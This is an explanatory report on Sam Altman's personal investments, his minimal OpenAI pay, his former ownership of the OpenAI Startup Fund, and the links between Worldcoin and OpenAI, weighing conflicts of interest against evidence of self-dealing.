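# Sam Altman's outside ventures and conflicts of interest at OpenAI

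## Altman's investments, his pay and what a conflict of interest is

Sam Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since 2019. He also personally owns stakes in several hundred other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. When OpenAI signs a contract with one of them, Altman may become richer.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It is now a for-profit company with outside shareholders, still governed by a nonprofit, which is now named the OpenAI Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, put the Foundation's stake at about 26% in October 2025, not counting rights to further shares. Altman holds almost no stake in OpenAI, and nearly all his wealth lies outside it, whereas most heads of large technology companies owe their fortunes to shares in the company they run.

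This arrangement drew attention in May 2026. A lawyer for Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, questioned Altman in court about his investments. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before it sells shares to the public. Altman rejects Musk's claims and testified that he stepped out of key discussions with companies he had invested in, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

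### From Y Combinator to Hydrazine

Altman's investing grew out of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that gives very young companies money and advice in return for shares. He joined its first group of founders in 2005 with Loopt, a location-sharing company that eventually sold for little more than it had raised. He became Y Combinator's president in 2014 and left in 2019 to run OpenAI (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024, *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*). Y Combinator also connected him with several companies discussed later in this report. Reddit's founders were in the same 2005 group, and Altman recruited the fusion company Helion into the programme shortly before he became chairman of Helion's board in 2015, according to the technology site GeekWire.

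Altman did much of his own investing through Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm he set up in 2012 with his brother Jack that now serves as his family office. The Information reported that Hydrazine also invests money from others, including the investor Peter Thiel. Altman and his brothers Jack and Max also started Apollo Projects, which backs riskier "moonshots".

The best-documented outside money came from the University of Michigan. A venture fund has a general partner, who controls it, and limited partners, who supply most of the cash. Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, used a public-records request to show that the university's endowment had become a limited partner in Hydrazine's fourth fund, with $75 million. Altman launched that fund in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The endowment had earlier put $105 million into Hydrazine's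 second fund and $18.7 million into Apollo Projects, for a total of nearly $200 million. It rarely commits more than $50 million at a time to any venture fund. Michigan was the only outside investor in the fourth fund, and it had also invested directly in OpenAI.

Altman was therefore raising new money for his own funds while he ran OpenAI, not just holding investments from his Y Combinator years, though none of this shows that OpenAI did anything for Hydrazine's benefit. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Mathews that he "spends only a small fraction of his time investing", keeps the board informed and follows a process for potential conflicts. He made more than 20 new investments in 2023, according to a count by the research firm PitchBook that Gulf News published.

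Altman also borrowed to invest. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), a Wall Street Journal survey of his portfolio, reported that a debt line from JPMorgan Chase had let him put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. The Journal wrote about the loan again in April 2026, and according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), he had pledged startup shares as collateral. Such loans usually let the bank demand more collateral or repayment if the pledged shares lose value. This gives a borrower a reason to care about his companies' current valuations as well as what they may be worth in ten years.

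Counts of Altman's investments differ because they include different things. Altman estimated that he and his funds together had invested in more than 400 companies, a figure Jin and his co-authors used. PitchBook found 125 personal investments since 2010, about two dozen more through Hydrazine and similar entities, and 280 deals on which he was lead partner at Y Combinator. These total roughly 430, so Altman's estimate may include the Y Combinator deals, though nobody has confirmed that.

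Estimates of value vary for similar reasons. In March 2024 Bloomberg's estimate was at least $2 billion, including $1.2 billion in Hydrazine funds and $434 million in Apollo Projects (Massa and Galpotthawela). Bloomberg left out companies where it could not establish his exact stake, such as Musk's Neuralink. Three months later the Journal valued the holdings he controls at $2.8 billion or more. By May 2026 Forbes estimated his net worth at $4 billion.

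The Journal published a second survey in June 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article openly hostile to Altman, the newspaper identified more than 80 companies in his portfolio, at least ten of which had reached agreements with OpenAI or were negotiating them. If that is right, most of the companies he partly owns have no known dealings with OpenAI. However, much of his money is in a few of the companies that do.

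### What OpenAI pays him

OpenAI pays Altman very little. Press accounts usually put his 2024 pay at $66,000. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists tax data showing $65,638 plus $48,036 in other compensation, which most press accounts leave out. His base pay was $24,143 in 2019 and has risen slowly since. His total compensation on the returns from 2019 to 2024 is about $420,000. In 2024 the board's chairman, Bret Taylor, received $140,000 as a director, more than the chief executive he oversees. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024) repeats Altman's remark that he gets "whatever the minimum for health insurance is".

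GeekWire reported, based on financial disclosures in the Musk case, that Altman's stake in Helion was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. A one percent change in its value equals about 250 years of his OpenAI salary.

Altman has told Congress and interviewers that he owns no equity in OpenAI. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he explained, "I'm doing this because I love it." Some OpenAI employees received profit-participation units, a form of pay that works much like shares, but a company spokesman told Massa and Galpotthawela that Altman held none of those either.

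There is a small exception. In an interview with Vanity Fair published in October 2026, he confirmed that he has no direct equity but said he has "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. The two statements can both be true, since a share in a fund that owns part of OpenAI is not a share in OpenAI. Still, someone who heard only the first would not have guessed that he stood to gain anything at all from OpenAI's value. And a sliver of something this large may not be small. Business Today gave about $850 billion as the reported value for a stock-market listing, and a hundredth of one percent of that is $85 million. (This is arithmetic to show the scale, not an estimate of his share.)

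### The nine companies in the court exhibit

The most specific public list of overlapping interests comes from the Musk trial. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a document covering nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held or had held a stake. It gave the fair market value of his holdings on 31 December 2025. Shares in a private company have no daily price, so their fair market value is an estimate of what a buyer would pay. The values below are those Reuters published, and a dash means Reuters gave none.

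| Company | Business | Altman's holding at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payments and financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million |
| Cerebras | Computer chips for AI | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online discussion site | None (sold by then) |
| Degree, known as Lattice | People-management software | – |
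| Humane | AI devices | – |
| Software Applications | AI software | – |
| Trialspark, now Formation Bio | AI-based drug development | – |

The four published values add up to about $2.6 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that, and so most of the headline figure of "more than $2 billion", is Helion, which has no revenue and has yet to sell any electricity. Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021 and $180 million into Retro, and told an interviewer that "all my liquid net worth" had gone into those two. Stripe, the second-largest entry, is by contrast an established payments company with many customers, and OpenAI's business seems unlikely to change its value much.

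Investors put more money into Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and Wallstreetcn, following the Journal, valued Altman's stake after that round at $4.1 billion or more. That would be about 26% of the company, which is plausible for someone who owned roughly a third before Helion issued new shares. On those numbers, his Helion stake alone is now worth more than everything with a published value on the December list combined.

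A snapshot at the end of 2025 also misses any gain Altman had already taken. The Reddit entry is empty because he had sold all his shares by then. But when OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, Reddit's share price jumped, and Jin and colleagues calculated that the stake held by Altman and his entities rose by $69 million to $754 million.

Such a list covers only Altman's holdings in companies that did business with OpenAI, so it also omits those that only held talks, such as the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which Hydrazine has a stake. It omits companies that may profit from the AI boom without any OpenAI contract, such as Exowatt, an energy startup Altman has invested in that wants to supply data centres. It also omits roles that come without shares. Altman sits on the board of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that OpenAI has backed, but according to Business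 Today he owns no equity in it.

The list also doesn't cover his colleagues. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Reuters trial coverage cited by the House Oversight Committee. Altman's stepping aside may therefore protect OpenAI less, because the person next in line may have an interest of his own.

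### The terms, with an invented example

Suppose Nora runs a software company and owns 30% of a battery maker. Investors value the battery maker at $100 million, so her stake is worth $30 million. The software company needs batteries for its data centres. The battery maker asks $50 million for them, and a rival offers equally good ones for $40 million. If the battery maker wins the order, investors will take it as a sign of success and double their valuation to $200 million, which would raise the value of Nora's stake to $60 million.

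A person has a *conflict of interest* when she makes a decision for an organisation and could gain personally from the decision, whether or not she acts on that interest. Nora has one as soon as her company starts choosing a supplier, and would have one even if her battery maker were the cheaper of the two. *Self-dealing* means using that position to make the organisation act for one's own gain. Nora would be self-dealing if she steered her company to the $50 million offer because of her stake. Writers on Altman often shift from the first term to the second. Conflicts of interest are fairly easy to establish from the documents, but self-dealing needs evidence about what he did and why.

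The battery contract would be a *related-party transaction*, meaning a deal between an organisation and a person or company with close ties to its leaders or large owners. Such deals are common, and many are harmless or even generous. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024) reported that OpenAI's early assets included a $10 million loan from Altman. The term also covers more than Altman's interests. The Information obtained figures from OpenAI's draft S-1, the registration document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Wallstreetcn, relaying those figures, reported that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, and gave Microsoft, which is both a shareholder and a supplier, as the example.

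A public S-1 would have to describe the significant related-party deals. OpenAI submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026, so the filing gave outsiders no official list of those deals (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

The nonprofit's tax return does not supply the missing information. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed, reports no business transactions with an officer or with an entity that met the 35% threshold for insider control. This is compatible with the court exhibit because the question concerns the nonprofit, which spent under $8 million that year, nearly all of it on grants. The for-profit companies beneath it hold the commercial contracts. Altman's share of Helion, roughly a third, would also have been just under the 35% threshold.

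*Recusal* means withdrawing from a decision in which one has a personal interest, but in ordinary speech the word covers different degrees of withdrawal. Nora could suggest the battery maker, vouch for it and discuss terms with its managers, then leave the room for the final vote. She would keep most of her influence that way. Or she could stay away from the subject altogether. GeekWire reported that when Molo asked what the word meant in the case of Helion, Altman said that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which would still allow him to propose a deal.

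All of this rests on the *duty of loyalty*, the legal duty of directors and officers to put the organisation's interests before their own. Under this duty, Nora may own part of a battery maker, but she may not make her company overpay by $10 million to benefit her stake. In a 2023 interview that Mathews quoted, Altman said his own rule was to avoid what is "directly an issue with the company you're running" and to "disclose everything". The first part has become harder to follow as OpenAI has moved into energy, chips and medicine, where he was already an investor.

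### Two readings of the missing equity

Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI can look like a safeguard. On this view, billions of dollars in OpenAI stock would constantly tempt a chief executive to release products too early or put revenue ahead of safety. Altman gave this reason himself, telling people that he did not want the seductions of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI, according to the Journal's 2024 survey. He also told The Information that he did not need the money. The arrangement also suited an organisation that began as a charity.

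Critics argue that because Altman has no shares in OpenAI but has billions of dollars in companies that OpenAI can enrich, he has more to gain from OpenAI's contracts than from its success. Public companies usually guard against this by restricting their top executives' outside investments and paying them largely in stock, according to Business Today's summary of the Journal's April 2026 report. Taylor told the Journal in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". If he is right, that answers the concern about secrecy, but Altman still has a financial interest in those companies.

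The second reading seems stronger to me, but it goes too far if it implies that shares in OpenAI would have solved the problem.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The second reading is the stronger one, but it promises too much if it implies that shares in OpenAI would have solved the problem."]

If Nora also owned 5% of the software company, the extra $10 million it pays for batteries would cost her $500,000, while her battery stake would still gain $30 million. Even if she owned the whole software company, she would lose $10 million and gain $30 million. Shares in the buyer offset very little when a single contract can double the valuation of a private supplier. But they can change where most of her fortune lies, and so which company she worries about. In OpenAI's case, others bear the cost of any overpayment. The Foundation, a charity with a stake of about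 26%, would bear roughly a quarter of it.

The first reading also has a gap, because Altman's portfolio gains from the AI boom that OpenAI leads. This gives him a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, even without owning it. Money may also not be his main motive. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked whether he does the job for power, Altman said this "would be closer to true", and added that he wants to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

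In 2024, OpenAI discussed giving Altman a stake as it considered becoming a for-profit business, Bloomberg Law reported. Two years later he still had none. According to Dina, he told Vanity Fair that turning down stock had been a mistake, because most people do not think about the world that way, and that it had become a "big trust-destroying thing".

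## The OpenAI Startup Fund, which Altman legally owned until 2024

Altman held no shares in OpenAI, but he legally owned its venture fund for more than two years. The OpenAI Startup Fund invests outside investors' money in young AI companies under OpenAI's name. OpenAI says that Altman held the fund as a temporary convenience and never stood to profit. SEC filings show that he controlled the fund but not who was to receive its profits, so OpenAI's statement is the only public evidence on that point.

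### How a venture fund normally works

The limited partners of a venture fund each promise a sum of money, called a commitment, and the general partner draws on it over several years as it finds startups to invest in. The general partner is usually a small company, and whoever controls that company decides what the fund buys and at what price, how it votes its shares, and when it sells them. Limited partners have little say after signing, and most fund contracts let them remove the general partner only in narrow circumstances.

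The managers charge a yearly management fee, commonly about 2% of the commitments, to pay for staff and offices. They also keep a share of the profits, usually 20%, after the limited partners have got their money back. Successful managers make most of their fortunes from this share, and they can earn it while investing little of their own money.

A company uses a corporate venture fund to invest in startups that may become its customers, suppliers or takeover targets. Traditionally, according to Quartz, the company puts up its own money and a third party manages it. Some corporate funds also take money from outsiders, which Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) called unusual but not unique. Even then, the parent company normally owns the fund.

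OpenAI put no money into its Startup Fund, and the fund belonged to Altman rather than to the company or the nonprofit above it, although he had once called it a "corporate venture fund", according to Axios.

### What the filings establish

OpenAI launched the fund in late 2021. Its management company has been on the SEC's register of investment advisers since 20 December 2021, according to FINTRX's database entry *OPENAI STARTUP FUND MANAGEMENT, LLC*. The fund filed a Form D, the notice that a private fund sends the SEC when it raises money. Nongaap's newsletter article *OpenAI Startup Fund* reports that an amended Form D of 24 May 2023 listed a total of $175 million from 14 investors and named Altman as "Manager of the General Partner".

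Form D does not require a fund to name its investors. Microsoft was one, and Mathews found that the University of Michigan, which had also backed Altman's own firm Hydrazine, was another. Most of the others are unknown. A separate filing reported that the fund had 742 beneficial owners in March 2023, which Nongaap could not reconcile with 14 investors. Some of the 14 may themselves be funds with many investors.

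Fortune (2024) reported that adviser registration filings showed Altman with more than 75% ownership. The SEC's form records ownership of the management company in bands, and the highest is "75% or more", so he may well have owned all of it. Owning the management company did not mean owning 75% of the startups, since the money in the fund, and most of any profit on it, belonged to the limited partners.

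Few people outside the fund seem to have noticed that Altman owned it until Axios reported it on 15 February 2024. OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted to start quickly and that putting the fund in Altman's name was "the easiest way to do that due to our structure". The company said it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary but wanted to establish a new board before changing the fund.

Six weeks later, a filing of 29 March 2024 removed Altman as the fund's owner and controller, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*. Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021. He had run its accelerator programme and led investments in companies such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Speak, a language-learning app. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to SEC filings cited in The Decoder's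 *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*.

### Was it temporary?

The arrangement ended about 29 months after the fund began raising money in October 2021. The Information reported that OpenAI was searching for an experienced venture capitalist to lead the fund, and Nongaap's chronology suggests that this was in the second quarter of 2023, well before Axios wrote about the arrangement. But OpenAI could have hired someone to run the fund while leaving ownership of its general partner with Altman.

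Better evidence is the *Form D* (2024) that a new entity, OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I, filed with the SEC on 2 February 2024, about two weeks before the Axios report. According to Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous digest of the filings, Hathaway signed the form and Altman's name did not appear on it. If the digest is right, OpenAI had stopped putting new vehicles in Altman's name before the press took an interest. But it had not stopped before the board dismissed him in November 2023, and the main fund stayed in his name until the end of March 2024.

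OpenAI's explanation also covers only the fund's start. A wish to move quickly in 2021 can explain why Altman's name was on the first paperwork, but not why he still owned the fund in May 2023, when it had $175 million in commitments. OpenAI has not said what about its structure made it difficult for the company to own the fund. A for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit could plausibly have run into tax or governance questions. But even if OpenAI couldn't easily own the fund, the owner didn't have to be its chief executive. Hathaway, who eventually took over, was involved from the beginning.

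So OpenAI probably did intend to change the arrangement at some point, but for two years it was in no hurry.

### The profit he says he had no claim to

When the transfer became public, OpenAI told Axios that the original structure had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", according to Quartz. Its spokesman Steve Sharpe had already told Fortune that Altman would receive no financial benefit from the fund. The absence of a personal investment would prove little by itself, because many fund managers invest little of their own money and still become rich from their share of the profits. Whether Altman had a right to fees or profits matters more.

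The sums at stake were considerable. The fund had raised $175 million and reported about $325 million in gross assets, a difference of $150 million. If the fund had sold everything at those values, a customary 20% share of the gain would have been $30 million. A 2% management fee on $175 million would have brought in another $3.5 million a year, though most of that would normally go on running costs. (The fund has not published its actual terms. Gross assets are also partly an estimate, and may include money raised for other vehicles, so $150 million is only a rough figure for the gain.)

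OpenAI says that Altman had no claim to any of this, and nobody has produced evidence that he did. The contracts between the general partner, its owner and the investors would settle the matter, but they are private. The legal owner of a general partner usually gets the profit share, but the contracts can assign it to somebody else, such as the staff who find the deals, or drop it. OpenAI told Axios and Fortune that Altman would not benefit, but did not say who would.

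There is some reason to believe the denial, because OpenAI made it publicly, repeatedly and without qualification, while fund investors who knew the real terms could have contradicted it. Thirty million dollars was also small compared with Altman's fortune, which was already in the billions. The profit share may have become much more valuable since, because several of the fund's early companies have grown quickly. Harvey alone had raised more than $1 billion by early 2026, according to F4 Fund's *OpenAI Startup Fund Research*, an investor database.

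### Control without profit

Even if OpenAI is right that Altman could never have profited from the fund, he raised its money from outside investors and decided where to invest it, according to Reuters. Other investors see backing from a fund with OpenAI's name on it as a sign that the leading AI company thinks well of a startup, and Altman could give or withhold that endorsement.

Someone who controls a fund can gain from it indirectly if he also has a large private portfolio. Suppose he owns 10% of a startup worth $50 million, a stake of $5 million, and the fund then invests at a valuation of $100 million. If he keeps nearly all of his percentage, his stake is now worth almost $10 million, though he has taken no fee or share of the fund's profit. There is no public evidence that Altman did this. But a statement that he had no financial interest in the fund does not rule it out, because the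 gain would come from outside the fund.

The University of Michigan's investments raise a similar problem. An institution that wants access to OpenAI and its Startup Fund has a reason to invest in Altman's own fund, Hydrazine. Michigan may have liked all three investments on their merits, and its first commitments to Altman's firms came before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. Altman still had a conflict of interest because he was raising money from the same investor for both OpenAI and his own fund, though nobody has shown that he used OpenAI's fund to attract money to Hydrazine.

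Altman's control of the fund mattered most in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November 2023. Because the board did not own the fund's general partner, it could not simply appoint a new one, as the parent of a normal corporate fund could. Axios asked whether Altman could have kept the fund had he stayed fired, and whether any contract would have prevented it. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract.

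Unless there was such a contract, Altman would have kept the fund. Microsoft, one of the fund's investors, had offered him a job that same week, so he might have controlled OpenAI's venture fund while working for another company. OpenAI would have had some leverage, since it could have objected to the use of its name and the investors might have pressed him to hand the fund over. But it would have had to negotiate for a fund it had publicly presented as its own with a man it had just fired. Altman returned within a week, so the question of who would keep the fund did not have to be settled then.

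### What the board knew

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he "didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund" while constantly describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a legal blog, published her remarks.

Toner claimed that Altman kept his ownership of the fund from the board. OpenAI's reply addressed why the directors had fired him but did not dispute this claim. The company referred PYMNTS to a statement it had given the podcast, in which Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, pointed to an outside review of the dismissal. The review had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors.

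The Form D of May 2023, with Altman's name on it, was on the SEC's public website six months before the dismissal, so his ownership was not strictly secret, and a director who looked would have found it. Some directors evidently did learn about the fund. The New York Times, as quoted by Nongaap, reported that board members worried that Altman was using it "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". But directors should not have to search a government database to learn what their chief executive owns. Altman's own stated rule was to "disclose everything", which would seem to obviously cover a fund with the company's name on it.

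Toner's other accusation, that the fund made Altman's claim to have no financial interest false, is weaker. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* takes her to mean a direct financial interest, since everyone knew that Altman was an active investor with plenty of indirect ones. On that reading the fund is a poor example, because even a full 20% profit share would have given him an interest in Harvey and Speak, not in OpenAI. His small indirect holding in OpenAI through Y Combinator is better evidence against what he told people. The fund is more relevant to his claim to be independent, because a director who personally owns an entity that trades on the company's name has a relationship with the company that the other directors need to know about.

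The 2026 Musk trial added little on this subject. In a recorded deposition shown to jurors, Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Five days later, according to the same outlet, Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped out of transactions as appropriate. Neither report mentions the fund. Altman's general assurance conflicts with Toner's specific complaint, and no published testimony resolves the matter.

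### The fund under Hathaway

Since the handover, the fund has kept investing and raised more money, mostly through special-purpose vehicles, which are small side funds that investors typically use to pool money for a single deal. The first three raised $10 million, $15 million and $5 million between February and May 2024, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024). *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* reported that a fifth raised more than $44 million. Ithildin counts six vehicles up to August 2025 and a total of about $304 million raised, including the original $175 million, but its figure for the second vehicle is $10 million higher than VCPost's.

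The transfer moved legal control of the fund from Altman to Hathaway, another individual, rather than to OpenAI, and the money still came from outsiders. Hathaway does not have Altman's portfolio or his authority over OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict. But the fund he controls depends on OpenAI's name, and Altman still runs OpenAI. How much informal influence Altman has kept over the fund's decisions is unknown.

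The fund's reported holdings include Harvey, Speak, the video editor Descript, the coding tool Cursor and the robotics companies Figure, 1X and Physical Intelligence. None of these is among the nine companies in the court exhibit. But Altman has never published a full list of his investments, so he could hold a small stake in any of them without the public knowing.

Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company, is the clearest potential overlap between the fund's investments and Altman's own ventures. F4 Fund's database lists it as a January 2026 investment by the Startup Fund and describes Altman as its founder. The database may have confused the fund with OpenAI itself, which has backed the company. Altman reportedly owns no equity in Merge Labs, so the investment, if the fund made it, would have helped a company he cares about without directly making him richer.

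In August 2026, news emerged of a second fund, worth $400 million, with OpenAI reportedly its only investor, according to Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*. OpenAI was again said to be looking for an experienced venture capitalist to lead it. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) also reported that all the money comes from OpenAI's balance sheet.

The second fund is much closer to a normal corporate venture fund. The gains should go to OpenAI and its shareholders, including the Foundation, and Altman doesn't have to court outside investors for it. But a conflict would be more serious for OpenAI if the fund considered a company he partly owns, because paying an inflated price would mean spending OpenAI's own money to raise the value of its chief executive's stake. In the first fund, Microsoft, Michigan and the other limited partners would have borne that cost.

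## Worldcoin and its links with OpenAI

Altman co-founded Worldcoin in 2019, the year he became OpenAI's CEO. The project, now called World, scans people's eyes to verify that they are human, gives them a digital identity to prove it online, and rewards them with its own cryptocurrency. Websites have more use for such proof as AI gets better at imitating people. OpenAI's ordinary work could therefore increase demand for World and benefit Altman, even if the two organizations never sign a contract.

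### The Orb, the identity and the token

A new user downloads an app and looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped camera. TIME's 2025 cover story, *The Orb Will See You Now*, describes the next steps. Sensors, including an infrared camera and a thermometer, check that a living person is present. A telephoto lens photographs the iris, and software converts the image into a 12,800-digit binary number called an iris code. The system compares this code with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. If it finds no match, the user receives a World ID and some of the project's token, WLD, worth about $42 at the time. A website that accepts World ID receives confirmation that the visitor is a person, but no other information about them.

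The hard part is searching for a match, because World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, or one person could collect many identities. A phone that unlocks by face compares one face with one stored face. A scanner that wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons would be good enough for a phone, but with ten million people enrolled in World, each newcomer would match ten strangers on average. At an event hosted by OpenAI in late 2023, Alex Blania, World's other leading founder, gave this as the reason for scanning irises, which carry more distinguishing detail than faces or fingerprints. OpenAI published the transcript.

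Tools for Humanity, which builds the Orb and the app, lists Blania as chief executive and Altman as chairman. A separate nonprofit, the World Foundation, holds the intellectual property. The foundation raised $52.5 million in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reported that Tools for Humanity had laid off staff a month earlier. World has grown more slowly than planned. By May 2025 it had verified 12 million people, against a target of 50 million by the end of that year.

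Tools for Humanity could charge websites for using World ID, but TIME found that investors were mainly interested in the token. Altman's share of the tokens is unknown. *Sam Altman's Worldcoin token nears $350 million market cap* (Weiss, 2023) gave the planned split: 75% for users, 13.5% for investors, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% in reserve. The company declined to tell Weiss Altman's allocation. Two years later, TIME confirmed that Altman was among the backers and staff who share the portion not meant for users. At the token's price then, the full eventual supply of WLD was worth about $12 billion, so each 1% was worth $120 million on paper. Most of those tokens were not yet in circulation, however, and a large holder could not have sold at that price. Altman's stake in Tools for Humanity itself is listed as undisclosed in Ithildin's unsigned dossier, *Tools for Humanity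 Corporation*.

According to an unnamed source close to Worldcoin, quoted in *Sam Altman’s role ‘not expected to change’ at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin* (Schwartz, 2023), Altman had no day-to-day role but advised on product design, joined staff meetings and appeared at public events.

### The problem and the solution

OpenAI's models write and talk like people and make realistic video, and its agents can browse websites and fill in forms. As such tools become cheap, websites can no longer rely on checks such as picture puzzles or a selfie with an identity card to keep bots out. They need another test, which World offers. If enough websites adopt it, Tools for Humanity can collect fees, World's token may rise in value, and Altman would become richer.

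Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert at Oxford, told Schwartz in 2023 that one Altman entity "manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution". Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, made a milder version of the point at an OpenAI event, saying AI was "kind of creating the problem and the solution". Altman himself has used the spread of AI content to promote World. In a keynote for World on 17 April 2026, he said AI now generates more than half of everything on the internet, according to a press release carried by the news agency AAP.

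Recusal does little to address this conflict of interest. Altman can stay out of a contract negotiation, but his job includes deciding how human OpenAI's products should sound and how soon to release its agents. Some of these decisions could affect World fairly directly. For example, if OpenAI put more effort into marking its output as machine-made, websites might have a little less need for proof that their users are human. There is no evidence that World has influenced any such decision.

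Altman's defenders can answer that he foresaw a real need. He started Worldcoin three years before ChatGPT came out, and Blania told TIME that most people, including Silicon Valley investors, thought the founders were "very stupid or crazy or insane". Other companies also make models that can pass for people, so websites would still have to deal with bots if OpenAI closed.

The need also has support from outside World. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed digital credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, could trace what its holder does across different websites. The paper is only partly independent evidence, since three of its 32 authors worked at OpenAI and another worked at the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in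 Tools for Humanity. But the authors did not endorse any particular system, and they preferred several competing issuers to a single one. They also wrote that credentials need not use biometrics; a government could, for instance, issue them to everyone with a tax number.

World's early history also counts against the idea that Altman set out to cause a problem so that he could sell the solution. Blania told his OpenAI audience that the founders first planned a currency that could share out the wealth AI would create, and that an eye scanner was "the last thing we planned to do". They needed one because people would otherwise claim their share twice. In TIME's account, Altman was already worried about bots in 2019, when he told Blania that people would soon be unable to assume that a human had made what they saw online. The company did, however, emphasize the bot problem much more once OpenAI's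 products had made it obvious.

Altman has a good answer to the charge of self-dealing if he foresaw a real need for World, but he still has a conflict of interest because he could profit from making that need more urgent. OpenAI is one of many causes of the bot problem, so making its products more deceptive to help World would be a roundabout way for him to get rich. He would have a far more direct interest if OpenAI had to choose an identity service and World was one of the candidates.

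When TIME's reporter pressed him on the argument, Altman said one could call convincing fake humans a downside of AI, but "it's not how I would naturally frame it". He responded to the question of how much power World might give its founders by pointing to a plan to give users control of the underlying technology over time. Because Tools for Humanity would remain a for-profit company, the plan would reduce his control more than his financial interest.

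### Contacts between World and OpenAI

Worldcoin and OpenAI have talked several times, but neither has announced a commercial agreement. In the table, "agreed" means both sides went ahead, "discussed" means a named person confirmed the talks, and "only reported" means the information comes from unnamed sources.

| Date | Contact | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | OpenAI hosts Blania, with Orbs on site | Agreed | The event took place |
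| Late 2023 | Joint policy research on proof of personhood | Discussed | No joint work announced |
| Late 2023 | Experiments in democratic governance of AI | Discussed | None announced |
| Late 2023 | Universal basic income trials | Discussed | None announced; Blania later dropped the subject |
| Late 2023 | Identity checks in OpenAI's services | Discussed | No known use of World ID |
| April 2024 | Possible partnership | Discussed | None announced |
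| January 2026 | Orb scans for a planned OpenAI social network | Only reported | OpenAI declined to comment |

The transcript of the 2023 event is the most informative record. Brundage asked Blania about a possible partnership, and Blania listed the four areas above. He had trouble remembering the fourth, which he said they had "discussed yesterday", so the two men had evidently also talked about it in private. Brundage reminded him, and Blania agreed that World could verify identities in OpenAI's services "if that turns out to be a problem". An audience member, apparently from OpenAI, said it already was, because people were abusing free computing power, and asked what it would cost to verify a person. Blania replied that it would be about $6, though he expected World's own network to cover the cost.

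The basic-income idea could have led to much larger payments. When asked where the money would come from, Blania suggested that a company like OpenAI could share a percentage of its revenue with all of World's users. OpenAI's money would then have given people a strong reason to join a network whose tokens Altman holds. But by 2025, Blania had "made the decision to stop talking" about basic income, he told TIME, and Altman was unsure whether it was the right answer.

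The 2024 policy paper on proof of personhood had two OpenAI researchers among its lead authors. It resembles the first item on Blania's earlier list, but no author gave Tools for Humanity as an affiliation, and no public evidence connects the paper to his proposal.

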